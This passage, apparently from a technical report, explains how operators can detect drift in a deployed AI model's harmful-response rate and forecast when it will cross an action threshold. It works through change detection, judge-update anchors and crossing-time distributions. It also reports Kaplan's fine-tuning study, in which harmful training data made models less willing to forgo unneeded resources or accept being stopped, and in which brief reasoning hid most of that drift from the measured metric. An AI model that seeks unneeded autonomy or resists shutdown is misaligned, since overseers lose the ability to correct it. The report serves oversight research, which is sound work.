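An alarm may go off because the provider of the AI judge has updated it, even if the deployed model's behavior hasn't changed. To distinguish judge updates from real drift, Li uses anchors, a fixed set of items that humans have already labeled. The current judge rescores one anchor at regular intervals. Since the items and their human labels never change, if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed. A second betting monitor tracks that gap.

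Li tested this on 1,200-item streams with a change at item 300. One of the changes replaced the judge with a different Gemini model that scored slightly more generously. The betting monitor detected this swap in 97% of runs on a dataset of assistant responses and 83% on a dataset of summaries, with false alarms on 3% of unchanged streams. A carefully calibrated Page–Hinkley detector, a relative of CUSUM, kept false alarms to 8% and 3% on the two datasets, respectively, but detected the swap in only 8% and 40% of runs.

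The anchors have to reveal a change in the judge before the resulting faulty scores set off the main alarm. With 200 anchors and a rescoring every fifth item, the system never attributed a simulated change in the judge to the product on the first dataset. With 50 anchors and a rescoring every twentieth item, it made that error in 48 of 60 runs, because the alarm went off long before the anchors revealed the change.

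Li also found that pooling hides drift. When quality fell on only one topic, a monitor of the overall score missed it at every budget tested, while separate monitors for each topic detected it at the same budgets. Similarly, in a preliminary run of Kaplan's test, the overall score across seven dimensions held steady while two of the dimensions shifted clearly. The operator whose compliance rate rises only on copyright prompts would benefit from monitoring those prompts separately. Each added monitor creates another chance of a false alarm, so every monitor needs stronger evidence before raising one. With Li's 30 combinations of topic and scoring criterion, the wealth required for an alarm rises from $10 to $300.

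### Why slow ramps are harder to detect than jumps

Early in a steady drift, each response provides almost no evidence of change because the rate has hardly moved, whereas after a sudden jump each response is fully informative from the start. The evidence per response grows with the square of the rate's distance from the baseline, so the total evidence of a steady drift grows roughly with the cube of time. Halfway through the time it takes to trigger an alarm, even a detector tuned to the exact drift has only about an eighth of the evidence it needs.

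For the operator whose rate rises from 2% by 0.25 points a week, the CUSUM tuned to a jump to 4% would, without noise, accumulate nothing until the rate passes 2.9%, in week 4. It would reach the alarm level of 11.5 just after week 7, when the true rate is 3.8%. If the rate had jumped straight to 3.8%, the alarm would have come in under two weeks.

Because of the delay, a six-week fix that begins after the week-7 alarm comes too late. It takes effect in week 13, and the rate crosses 5% in week 12. Lowering the alarm level to 6.2 moves the alarm to just after week 6, which is barely soon enough.

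GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* simulates a much worse delay. An assistant's hallucination rate stays at 28% for 15 weeks, then climbs steadily to 63% over the next 30. Each week the monitor receives 100 AI verdicts and 20 human labels. The true rate passes the 30% threshold in week 18, but the monitor raises no alarm until week 38, when the true rate is about 55%. Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole history, because that average doesn't pass 30% until week 25. The monitor then needs another 13 weeks to gather enough evidence from the small samples. An alternative method, which computes a new confidence interval every week, raises its first alarm in week 10, before the drift begins.

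### Signals that may move earlier

If the metric responds slowly, an operator can monitor something more sensitive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that looks for changes in the model rather than in its compliance rate. Unlike the log-probability method described earlier, B3IT needs only the model's output.

One detection method relies on border inputs, which are prompts where the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time. On a border input, it alternates between the tied tokens, and a tiny change in the weights can break the tie. There is a proof that, as temperature approaches zero, the detectability of a small change grows without limit if the tie is exact and falls to zero if it isn't.

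Border inputs are easy to find by sending random prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. For most of the commercial APIs tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. In laboratory tests, B3IT performed about as well as methods that use log probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next-best method that uses output alone. The researchers also tried it on 131 live endpoints.

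Like the earlier method, B3IT doesn't show which way the metric moved, but it can date the change, perhaps weeks before the change would show up in the compliance rate. The operator can then grade a large sample right away instead of waiting for the weekly batches.

Richer signals also make it easier to misjudge the noise. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) simulate a monitor for AI agents at banks. It converts each agent's written reasoning into a list of 128 numbers, averages 500 such lists from before deployment, and measures how far the average of the latest 100 has moved. One way to set the alarm level is to split the original 500 in half and measure how far apart the halves are. Calibrated this way, the monitor flagged about 90% of the highest-risk agents that had not changed, when the intended rate was 5%.

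The cause was a mismatch in sample sizes. The variance of the comparison is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 in use but only 1/250 + 1/250 in the calibration, so the real noise is 50% larger. In 128 dimensions the distance due to noise varies by only about an eighth of its mean, so a 50% error puts nearly every unchanged agent over the threshold. Resampling with the correct sizes, 500 and 100, solved the problem. The monitor then passed all ten unchanged agents and flagged all seven that the researchers had altered. The data were synthetic and the alterations large, so the simulation is better evidence of the calibration error than of how well such a monitor would detect real drift.

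A leading indicator is a signal that moves before the metric does. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) compares two monitors in a simulation with eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited. The first monitor counts prohibited actions. The second compares the whole distribution of actions with the expected one, using a standard distance called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Each monitor receives 400 decisions per step and gives a false alarm in at most 5% of runs without drift.

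The monitor of the whole distribution gave a median warning of 65 steps before prohibited actions passed the 10% violation threshold, compared with 12 steps for the count of prohibited actions. For an operator with a long lead time, the earlier warning could leave enough time for a fix.

However, the researchers designed the drift so that only the mix of permitted actions changed for 70 steps before prohibited actions began to rise. They caution that the result doesn't show that one monitor is better in general. The early warning disappears if real agents don't change their mix of permitted actions before misbehaving, and the monitor will raise false alarms if the mix changes for harmless reasons, such as a new group of customers.

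### When did the change happen?

An alarm indicates that something has changed, but a forecast also needs the date. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, estimate it through the run length, the time since the last change. At each step the run length either grows by one or drops to zero. The method keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates them all when new data arrive:

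- The run continues: multiply its previous probability by (1 − h) and by the probability of the new data under that run.
- A new run starts: multiply the previous total by h and by the probability of the new data if the old rate no longer applies.

The method then rescales the results to add up to 1. The chance of a change at each step is h. Many versions keep h constant, including the one in *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021).

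An operator who rents a model could base h on the 0.86 changes per endpoint-year reported earlier, or about 1.7% a week. Suppose the rate of harmful responses has long been 2%, and that after a change any rate from 0 to 10% is equally likely. If the next batch of 1,000 responses contains 30 harmful ones, the probability that a change has just happened is still only 2%. With 35 it is 21%, and with 40 it is 88%. The operator can raise h in a week when the provider announces a release, and the same data will then give a higher probability of a change.

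A forecast can use all of these probabilities, so it doesn't depend on choosing one date for the change. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) describes making a prediction for each possible run length and averaging the predictions, weighting each by the probability of its run length. For a drifting metric, each run needs its own slope as well as its own level.

A slope fitted without allowing for a change point can be too steep or too shallow. Suppose the true rate is 2% for eight weeks, then jumps to 4% and stays there for eight more. A straight line fitted to all 16 weekly readings rises by 0.19 percentage points a week and reaches the 5% threshold in week 19, three weeks after the last reading, even though the true rate has been flat since the jump.

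The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the rate is 2% for eight weeks and then rises by 0.25 percentage points a week for six weeks, to 3.5%. At that pace it will reach 5% in six more weeks, so the operator has to start a six-week fix today. A line fitted to all 14 weekly readings has a slope of only 0.11 points a week and puts the crossing in week 31, 17 weeks away.

Using only the six readings since the change removes this bias but leaves little data. With 1,000 responses a week, the slope's standard error is about 0.13 points, half the slope itself. The slope fitted to all 14 weeks has a standard error of about 0.03, so it looks much more reliable even though it is less than half the true slope. A slope fitted just after an alarm will usually be too steep, because alarms tend to follow readings that happen to be high. A few more weeks of data will tend to bring the estimate down.

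## How is a trend turned into a distribution of crossing times?

The operator gets the 12-week forecast by dividing the 3 points left to the threshold by a slope of 0.25 points a week. To turn that forecast into a distribution, the operator has to estimate how wrong the slope might be and how far the true rate might stray from the line even if the slope is right.

Engineers who study wear have methods for both. In their tutorial, the source of the tire example, Clark and colleagues still describe modeling the degradation of AI performance as future work. The compliance rates below are therefore worked examples, not results from deployed models.

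### How far does an error in the slope move the date?

Suppose the operator fits a straight line by least squares to n weekly readings, each of which has a standard deviation of s around the line. The standard error of the slope is

s · √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

With eight readings and s = 0.44, where s is the sampling error at a 2% rate, the standard error of the slope is about 0.07 percentage points a week. Two standard errors either way gives slopes from 0.11 to 0.39, which correspond to crossings from week 26 to week 8.

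The range of crossing dates is lopsided because the time until crossing is the remaining distance divided by the slope. Lowering the slope by a given amount therefore delays the crossing more than raising it by the same amount brings it forward. If the range of slopes includes zero, there is no latest date, because the metric might never cross the threshold. The table shows how the range narrows with more readings, for a fitted slope of 0.25 and a remaining distance of 3 points.

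| Weekly readings | Standard error of slope | Earliest crossing | Latest crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | week 5 | never |
| 8 | 0.07 | week 8 | week 26 |
| 12 | 0.04 | week 9 | week 17 |
| 16 | 0.02 | week 10 | week 15 |

Doubling the number of readings cuts the standard error by a factor of almost three. But if an operator with eight readings waits for eight more, the rate will probably be near 4% by then, four weeks from the threshold, and the fix takes six weeks. Larger weekly batches reduce the error without the wait. If the operator had graded 4,000 responses a week instead of 1,000, s would be half as large, and eight readings would put the crossing between weeks 9 and 16.

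All these ranges assume today's rate is exactly 2%. But the operator estimates that rate from the same noisy readings as the slope, and a line that is too steep also tends to end too high, so both errors shift the predicted crossing date in the same direction. Allowing for both widens the eight-reading range to between 6.5 and 30.5 weeks.

Drug companies do a similar calculation to set expiry dates. As Clark and colleagues describe, they store the drug, measure attributes such as potency over time, often fit a straight line, and find when an attribute reaches its specification limit.

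### What if the true rate wanders?

A straight line with measurement noise assumes that the true rate rises by the same amount every week. A rate sampled from live traffic probably won't, because the mix of users and requests keeps shifting. The usual way to allow for this is a Wiener process with a trend:

m(t) = m(0) + vt + σB(t)

Here v is the average weekly rise (called the drift), B(t) is a standard random walk in continuous time, and σ is the volatility. After t weeks, the random part has a standard deviation of σ√t. With σ = 0.5, that is half a point after one week and one point after four. Sampling noise affects only one reading, but a random move in the true rate carries over into the following weeks.

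The crossing time of such a process has an inverse Gaussian distribution. Lee and Whitmore give the formula for a process that falls to zero. For a process that rises through a distance d, it becomes

P(T ≤ t) = Φ((vt − d)/(σ√t)) + exp(2vd/σ²) · Φ(−(vt + d)/(σ√t))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The mean is d/v and the standard deviation is √(dσ²/v³).

For the operator, with d = 3, v = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the mean crossing time is 12 weeks and the standard deviation is 6.9 weeks. The distribution has a long right tail, so most paths (61%) cross by the mean. The most likely crossing time is around week 7, and the median is just after week 10. The chance of crossing within the six-week lead time is 15.8%.

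The chance that the rate is *above* the threshold at week 6 is only 11.0%. The other 4.8% comes from paths that reached 5% earlier and then fell back. The formula's two terms give these two probabilities. Without a trend, a path that has just touched the threshold is equally likely to be above or below it at week 6, so the chance of having crossed is exactly twice the chance of being above. An upward trend makes falling back less likely, which is why the second probability here is less than half the first.

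The operator needs the 15.8% figure if they have promised to act as soon as the rate reaches 5%, and the 11.0% figure if they have promised to act when the rate is above 5% at a review in week 6.

The volatility σ has no effect on the mean, but it changes the chance of crossing within six weeks from 1% at σ = 0.25 to 42% at σ = 1. Eight readings are too few to estimate σ well. The variance of the change from one reading to the next is σ² + 2s², because the path moves once and each reading adds its own error. This variance is 0.64 at σ = 0.5 and 0.39 at σ = 0. An estimate of it from seven changes has a standard error of more than half its value, so the operator could not tell a wandering rate from a steady one. Sampling an unchanged model twice, as in Kaplan's null test, gives a separate estimate of s, but estimating σ requires a longer record, perhaps from the months before the drift began.

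Volatility also makes the slope harder to estimate. If the true rate varies randomly with σ = 0.5, its average weekly rise over seven weeks has a standard error of 0.5/√7, or 0.19, even if every reading is perfect. The straight-line formula's 0.07 is then far too small. Grading more responses won't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from random changes in the true rate rather than from sampling. Including it raises the chance of crossing within six weeks from 16% to 23%.

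If there is no trend, the mean and variance of the crossing time are both infinite, as *On competing risk and degradation processes* points out. But the probability of crossing within a fixed horizon is still usable. With σ = 0.5 and no trend, the operator's rate has a 1.4% chance of crossing within 6 weeks and 8% within 12.

### Why aren't separate forecasts for each week enough?

Most forecasting software gives a value, a range or a distribution for each future date separately. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) prove in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that such forecasts, however accurate for each date, cannot determine the probability of an event that depends on the whole path, such as a threshold crossing.

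The weekly forecasts leave out how the metric's values on different dates are related. In the operator's Wiener process, the chance of being above 5% rises from almost zero in week 1 to 50% in week 12. If the same half of the possible paths accounts for all the values above 5%, the chance of having crossed by week 12 is 50%. If different paths are above 5% in different weeks, it could be as much as 100%. Both cases match every weekly forecast.

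A common shortcut is to treat the weeks as independent. If pⱼ is the chance of being above the threshold in week j, the chance of not having crossed by week k is then

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

The table compares this with the correct figures for the operator's process.

| | By week 6 | By week 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% on that date | 11% | 50% |
| Above 5% on at least one weekly date so far | 12% | 55% |
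| Reached 5% at any moment so far | 16% | 61% |
| Shortcut that treats weekly dates as independent | 19% | 94% |

The shortcut should match the second row, but by week 12 it is badly wrong. It treats each week as an independent draw, but a path that is low in week 11 will probably still be low in week 12. Perez-Diaz and colleagues warn that the independence assumption ignores this persistence.

Reading a crossing date off a line through the weekly medians has a similar problem, because the line is smoother than any individual path. In the example, the line reaches 5% in week 12, but most of the paths have already crossed by then.

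Whole paths answer the question directly. The operator can simulate them as follows:

1. Draw a current level and a slope from the range of values that the readings support.
2. Move the rate forward a week at a time, adding the slope and a random step.
3. Record the first week in which the rate reaches 5%, or that it never does within the horizon.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and count the share of paths that have crossed by each week.

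With 10,000 paths, the simulation error on a probability of 16% is about 0.4 percentage points. The simulation can also include complications that the formula leaves out. For example, the operator can end the trend on the date of a planned release, or add sampling noise to each week's value to forecast when a *reading* will set off the formal trigger.

Most ready-made forecasting tools don't produce paths. Perez-Diaz and colleagues surveyed 53 general-purpose forecasting models, most of them neural networks trained on many kinds of time series, and only 11 generated whole paths. One of these was Chronos. Its successors forecast each date separately, which made them faster and more accurate but less useful for crossing times. A user can join such forecasts into paths with a copula, a function that specifies how values on different dates move together. The forecasts don't determine the copula,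 so the user has to estimate it from past data.

Some decisions need only a separate forecast for each date. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) forecast a classifier's future error rates from only 10 to 20 past datasets and models. They give each future error rate a Beta distribution, which stays within fixed bounds, and treat the dates as independent. This suits their goal of minimizing the expected total cost of errors and retraining, because an expected total depends only on the average for each date. The method beat existing ones on seven datasets. Because the forecasts treat the dates as independent, they could not reliably predict when the error rate will first pass 10%.

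### What can earlier deployments add?

So far the operator has used readings from one model only. A general path model combines readings from many similar units. Each unit has its own path, and the model describes how the paths vary. With straight lines,

reading of unit i at time t = aᵢ + bᵢt + error, with bᵢ ~ Normal(b̄, τ²)

where b̄ is the average slope across units and τ is the standard deviation of the slopes. Clark and colleagues illustrate this with 15 telecommunications lasers that needed more and more current to give the same light. Each laser's line had its own slope, and a laser counted as failed once its current had risen by 10%.

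For an AI developer, the units could be earlier versions of a model or copies fine-tuned for different customers. Suppose the slopes of past deployments averaged 0.10 points a week, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A new deployment that starts 3 points below the threshold needs a slope of at least 0.25 to cross within 12 weeks. That is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so the chance is about 7%. The developer can calculate this before taking any readings from the new model.

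As readings arrive, Bayesian updating combines them with this history. If the new model's own readings give a slope b with standard error e, the updated estimate is

(b̄/τ² + b/e²) / (1/τ² + 1/e²)

This is an average in which the more precise source gets more weight. Suppose the new model's own slope is 0.25 every time the developer calculates it, and the current rate is 2% in each case. After four readings, the updated slope is 0.13, which puts the crossing 23 weeks away. After eight readings it is 0.20, or 15 weeks, and after 16 it is 0.24, or just over 12 weeks.

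This caution helps soon after an alarm, when fitted slopes tend to be too steep. But if the new model is drifting for a reason that none of the earlier models had, the history makes the crossing look further off than it is. This error is largest in the first weeks, when there is still time to prepare a fix.

A model that allows for several kinds of unit reduces this problem. Clark and colleagues describe a study of road sections in Florida, where inspectors measure roughness every year and a section needs maintenance when its roughness reaches 180 inches per mile. The study modeled the roads as belonging to groups with different trends and estimated the number of groups from the data. The forecast of a section's remaining life became more precise as its own measurements came in. A similar model for AI deployments could have one group that stays flat and another that drifts. A few high readings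 from a new deployment would raise the probability that it belongs to the drifting group, whereas a model with a single average would pull its slope toward zero.

Updating also works with a Wiener process. *A Joint Chance-Constrained Stochastic Programming Approach for the Integrated Predictive Maintenance* (2022), which schedules maintenance in power systems, starts with normal distributions for each component's initial level and trend. A simple formula updates both distributions from sensor readings, and the remaining life then follows an inverse Gaussian distribution. *A comprehensive study on causal discovery between degradation paths* (2026) combines a random starting level, a random slope, volatility and measurement error in one model.

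Clark and colleagues recommend general path models in most cases, mainly because they make it easier to include knowledge of what drives the change. But they acknowledge that these models treat departures from the smooth path as error, and so can understate the uncertainty in the crossing time when those departures are large. In the operator's example, the chance of crossing within six weeks is about 1 in 9,000 with a straight line and a slope error of 0.07, but about 1 in 6 with a Wiener process and σ = 0.5.

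### How can the model keep a rate between 0 and 100%?

A compliance rate can't leave the range from 0 to 100%, but a straight line eventually will. Extended backward, the operator's line reaches zero eight weeks ago and is negative before that. The standard remedy is to fit the line to the logit of the rate p:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit can take any value, and converting it back always gives a rate between 0 and 1.

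The choice of scale also changes the forecast. At a rate of 2%, a rise of 0.25 percentage points a week equals 0.128 logits a week. The 5% threshold is 0.947 logits away, so a straight line in logits crosses it after 7.4 weeks, while a straight line in percentage points takes 12. The logit line crosses sooner because at low rates a steady rise in logits is nearly exponential growth, here about 13% a week. An operator whose fix takes six weeks would have about a week and a half to decide under the logit forecast, compared with six weeks under the other.

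The operator can rarely tell from the readings which scale is right. Over eight weeks, the logit line differs from a straight one by only about 0.13 percentage points, well below the sampling noise. Clark and colleagues caution that a model can fit the observed data well and still extrapolate poorly, and they recommend testing how much the results depend on the assumptions. Here the operator could run the forecast on both scales. If the two dates would lead to different decisions, the operator needs other evidence about the shape of the trend, such as knowledge of its cause.

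The logit of zero is minus infinity, so a batch with no harmful responses has no usable logit. At a true rate of 0.2%, about one in seven batches of 1,000 responses contains no harmful ones. Modeling the counts instead of transforming the readings solves this problem. In this model, each week's number of harmful responses follows a binomial distribution, and the logit of the underlying rate follows the trend.

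The UK AI Security Institute uses a similar structure for tests at a single point in time. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents software that ends an evaluation once its results are precise enough. For pass/fail scores, the software gives each test item its own logit, normally distributed around a group average. The more traditional Beta-Binomial model was less reliable to compute. When the estimated rate is below 1%, the software multiplies its uncertainty by five before checking whether to stop, so that it doesn't miss rare successes. With a weekly trend added to the group average, such a model could track a compliance rate on a fixed list of prompts.

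### Which model suits which metric?

A straight line with an uncertain slope suits a metric that changes smoothly for a known reason. For example, it suits the gradual rollout of a new version if the operator ends the line when the rollout ends. It is usually a poor choice for live traffic, where the true rate rises and falls.

A Wiener process can model a metric that moves both up and down. For this reason, *Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships for reliability analysis* (2026) prefers it to gamma and inverse Gaussian processes, which can only move in one direction. *LAST-RAG* (2026) recommends gamma processes for direct measures of irreversible damage, such as the depth of corrosion, and Wiener processes for indirect signals such as vibration, which can fall for a while even as the machine gets worse. A compliance rate is more like vibration, because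 it can fall for a week when users happen to ask easier questions.

Some metrics, such as running totals, can only go up. Suppose the operator has committed to act at the tenth confirmed serious incident, and incidents occur at random, averaging one a week. Lee and Whitmore give the distribution of the waiting time until the tenth incident, which is called an Erlang distribution. Its mean here is ten weeks, and the chance of reaching ten incidents within six weeks is about 8%. Since a total never falls, the chance of having crossed the threshold by a date equals the chance of being at or above it on that date, so separate forecasts for each week are enough here.

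Other metrics tend to return to a normal level. A compliance rate might jump when a jailbreak circulates online and fall when the developer blocks it. For this pattern, Lee and Whitmore describe the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a Wiener process with a pull toward a fixed level. Extrapolating the latest rise would predict far too many crossings. The operator should instead estimate how often normal fluctuations reach 5%, which again requires a long record.

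For an agent partway through a task, the natural unit of time is a step, and the metric may have only a few risk levels. *SafetyDrift* uses a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each level to every other. It estimates that an agent at even a mild risk level in a communication task has an 85% chance of committing a violation within five steps.

General path models need a collection of comparable deployments, so they suit developers and large platforms better than a company that rents one model. Even a few deployments can help, though they provide little information about how much slopes vary. Guidance on drug stability generally suggests a minimum of only three batches. According to Clark and colleagues, some statisticians therefore prefer to estimate each batch separately, while others treat the batches as a sample from all future ones. A developer with three earlier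 deployments would face the same choice.

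## How far can a curved or sudden path be forecast?

Suppose a metric was 1% four weeks ago and is 2% now. A straight line through those two points reaches the 5% action threshold in 12 weeks. An exponential curve, doubling every four weeks, reaches it in 5.3 weeks. An S-curve with a ceiling of 4% never reaches it.

| Curve | 7 weeks ago | Now | In 4 weeks | In 8 weeks | In 12 weeks | Reaches 5% |
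|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.25% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% | week 12 |
| Exponential | 0.59% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 16% | week 5.3 |
| S-curve | 0.51% | 2% | 3% | 3.6% | 3.9% | never |

If the growth is exponential, an operator who needs six weeks to make a fix is already slightly too late. All three shapes are plausible for an AI model. A feedback loop like the one behind ChatGPT's goblins could produce exponential growth, at least for a while. The gradual rollout of a version with a 4% rate would produce something like the S-curve.

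### Can eight readings pick the right curve?

Suppose the true path is exponential, and an operator with eight weekly readings of 1,000 responses each fits a straight line and an exponential curve, then keeps whichever fits better. By a rough calculation, the operator would pick the exponential only about 63% of the time. A test for curvature at the usual 5% level would detect the curve about one time in ten. To detect it 80% of the time, the operator would have to grade about 19,000 responses a week.

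The exponential and the S-curve are even harder to tell apart. Over the past seven weeks they differ by less than 0.1 percentage points, while a single reading has a standard error of 0.2 to 0.4 points. If the S-curve is the true path, it fits better than the exponential only about 56% of the time.

Waiting helps to distinguish the three curves, but not soon enough. In four weeks the exponential will be at 4% and the other two at 3%, a gap of nearly two standard errors for a single reading. But an exponential path would then be only 1.3 weeks from the threshold. The straight line and the S-curve take longer to tell apart, because they meet again in week 4 and are only 0.4 points apart in week 8.

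### A different clock

One way to handle a curved path is to change the unit of time so that the path becomes straight. Statisticians call this a time-scale transformation. They replace the calendar time t with a function Λ(t):

m(t) = m(0) + vΛ(t) + σB(Λ(t))

This is the Wiener process from the previous section with Λ(t) in place of t. The formula for its crossing time still works with the same substitution.

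A common choice is Λ(t) = t^q, where t is the time since the drift began. The drift speeds up if q is above 1 and slows down if q is below 1. Suppose the metric started drifting from 1% four weeks ago, is now at 2%, and has a threshold of 5%. It will cross the threshold 4 × 4^(1/q) weeks after the drift began. The remaining time is 12 weeks if q is 1, four weeks if q is 2, and 60 weeks if q is ½. Eight noisy readings can't determine q well, and the forecast also depends on when the drift began.

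The method works better when the operator can measure the quantity that the metric moves with, such as the number of conversations, instead of guessing the shape of the curve. Suppose the metric rises by 0.25 points for every million conversations, perhaps because the developer keeps training on them. At a million conversations a week, the remaining 3 points take 12 weeks. If traffic grows by 10% a week, they take less than eight. The metric's path over calendar time is then curved, but the operator can forecast it from its own traffic plans.

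### A second phase

Some paths change speed abruptly. A two-phase model gives the metric one slope before a change point and another after it. Suppose the metric is at 2% and rising by 0.1 percentage points a week, with a 5% chance each week of switching to a rise of 0.5 points a week. Without a switch, it reaches the 5% threshold in week 30. But there is about a 30% chance that the switch comes within roughly seven weeks, early enough for the metric to cross the threshold by week 12.

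If the fast phase begins in week 5, when the rate is 2.5%, the rate will reach 5% five weeks later. The fix takes six weeks, so an operator who waits for the fast phase before starting the fix will be too late, even if they notice the change immediately.

Readings from the slow phase contain no information about the chance of a switch or how fast the metric will move afterward. The operator has to estimate both from earlier deployments or from knowledge of what could cause the switch.

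### Averaging over curves

An operator who can't choose a curve can keep several and give each a weight:

P(T ≤ t) = w₁P₁(T ≤ t) + w₂P₂(T ≤ t) + …

Here Pₖ is the probability of crossing under curve k, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights on the three curves in the table, and ignoring the uncertainty within each, the chance of crossing is one in three within the six-week lead time and two in three by week 12. The chance of never crossing is one in three.

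Bayesian averaging starts with weights based on prior judgment and shifts them toward the candidate curves that fit the data better. Eight readings hardly shift them. If the drift is exponential, the readings typically change the odds between the exponential and the straight line by a factor of about 1.2. The weights therefore come almost entirely from what the operator believes about the cause of the drift, and any curve not included among the candidates gets no weight.

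### A disposition that moves while the metric stays flat

The best experimental evidence on the shape of drift in language models comes from Kaplan, whose null test was described earlier. Kaplan made two small open models drift on purpose and measured how much. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase.

Each fine-tuning run used 6,000 medical questions with answers. Kaplan varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful (the dose) from none to all and kept everything else the same. Kaplan always compared the results with a copy of the model trained only on correct advice, which separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning.

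None of the main test questions was about medicine. One set of 30 questions tested self-interest by checking whether the model declines resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't need. Another tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and a third consisted of 35 harmful requests from HarmBench.

In the null test, two samples from the same model version differed by 0.6 percentage points on average in self-interest across 40 versions. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for two of the 40, which is the expected 5%. Kaplan defines the smallest detectable drift as the change the test would find 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, it was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for the noisier cases, Llama and Qwen without reasoning. For the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so a metric like the operator's would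 need many more prompts.

The table shows how far the share of aligned answers on self-interest moved, in percentage points, compared with the model trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

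With reasoning on, Qwen showed no detectable change up to a dose of 75%, then dropped about 9 points at 90%. With reasoning off, the same fine-tuned models got steadily worse, and at a dose of 100% the share of aligned answers had fallen 43 points, from 87.8% to 44.8%.

Suppose an operator had committed to act once the aligned share fell by 5 points. With reasoning off, the metric would cross that threshold at a dose just above 25%. With reasoning on, it would cross somewhere between 75% and 90%, and the operator would not be able to tell from the earlier readings that it was close.

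Extrapolation would have worked on only one of these two series. A straight line through the reasoning-off results at 25%, 50% and 75% predicts a fall of 42 points at 100%, almost exactly what Kaplan measured. Including the starting point at zero changes the prediction to 38. With reasoning on, the same calculation predicts a fall of about 2 points, but the actual fall was 12.

Kaplan also measured the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. In Qwen, the measurement most closely related to self-interest had completed 71% of its full shift by the 75% dose, even though the model's answers after reasoning had barely changed. But such measurements are hard to interpret alone. Training on correct advice caused about twice as much shift as the harmful content then added, yet it did not make the model's answers about self-interest less aligned.

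Brief reasoning before answering hid most of the drift. In a separate run at the 75% dose, the metric fell 21 points when the model answered without reasoning, but only 5 points when it first reasoned for up to 256 tokens. The model doesn't seem to have been concealing bad intentions, since fewer than 2% of replies paired misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. One explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly.

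A metric can stay flat while the underlying disposition changes, and it can then jump suddenly. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. If an operator did this to the 75% model, its aligned share would immediately fall by tens of points, with no new training. Tracking the metric with reasoning both on and off would be an easy precaution.

Retraining on harmless data can also change a compliance rate. Qwen trained only on correct medical advice refused harmful requests 31 percentage points less often than the original model when reasoning was off, and Llama refused them 19 points less often. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and treats them as exploratory.

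Two of the study's limits matter especially for crossing times. Kaplan deliberately caused the drift, in two models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it isn't clear whether a provider's updates would follow similar curves. The curves also show change with training dose, not time, because Kaplan trained a separate copy for each dose, usually once, instead of following one model as it changed. A steady fall with dose becomes a steady fall over time only if the harmful share of the training data also grows steadily.

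### Do fluctuations give a warning?

A metric's fluctuations might show that a sudden change is near even when its average level doesn't. This idea comes from the study of tipping points, where a small further push moves a system into a very different state. Many such systems recover from disturbances more slowly as they approach the tipping point, a pattern researchers call critical slowing down.

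Consider a metric that returns to its normal level after each disturbance. Let x be its distance from that level, and suppose that a fraction φ of this distance remains a week later:

x(next week) = φ · x(this week) + new random shock

The fraction φ is also the lag-one autocorrelation, which is the correlation between one week's value and the next. If the shocks have variance s², the variance of x is s²/(1 − φ²). When φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance almost quadruples even though the shocks are no larger. The usual warning sign is therefore a rise in both variance and autocorrelation.

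To get a date from this sign, a forecaster needs a model of the tipping point. Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, describe the most common one, the fold:

dx/dt = −b(x² − α)

While α is positive, the system has a stable state at √α and recovers from small disturbances at a rate of 2b√α. As α falls to zero, the recovery rate also falls to zero, and then the stable state disappears. The square of the recovery rate is proportional to α, so if α falls at a constant rate, the squared recovery rate falls in a straight line. A forecaster can extend that line to zero to estimate when the stable state will disappear.

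The method has had some success on past events. In an after-the-fact test described in *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010), it used sediment from the tropical Pacific and gave an excellent prediction for a shift to a much colder climate about 34 million years ago. But not every sudden change gives this kind of warning. Random shocks can push a system into a new state while the conditions that determine its stability stay the same (*Predicting tipping points*, 2026). According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), a large review of field data rarely found detectable threshold responses in ecosystems, and records of the necessary length and quality are scarce.

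For a compliance rate, the warning signs would be weak. If the autocorrelation φ rose from 0.5 in one year to 0.7 in the next, the difference would be only about 1.3 standard errors, even with 52 readings a year free of sampling noise. Sampling noise lowers the measured autocorrelation and makes the rise even harder to detect. It can also produce a false warning, because the noise in a measured rate grows with the rate. When the true rate goes from 2% to 4%, the sampling variance of a 1,000-response batch nearly doubles, even if the behavior is just as stable. There is also no slowing down before a step caused by a new release.

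### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

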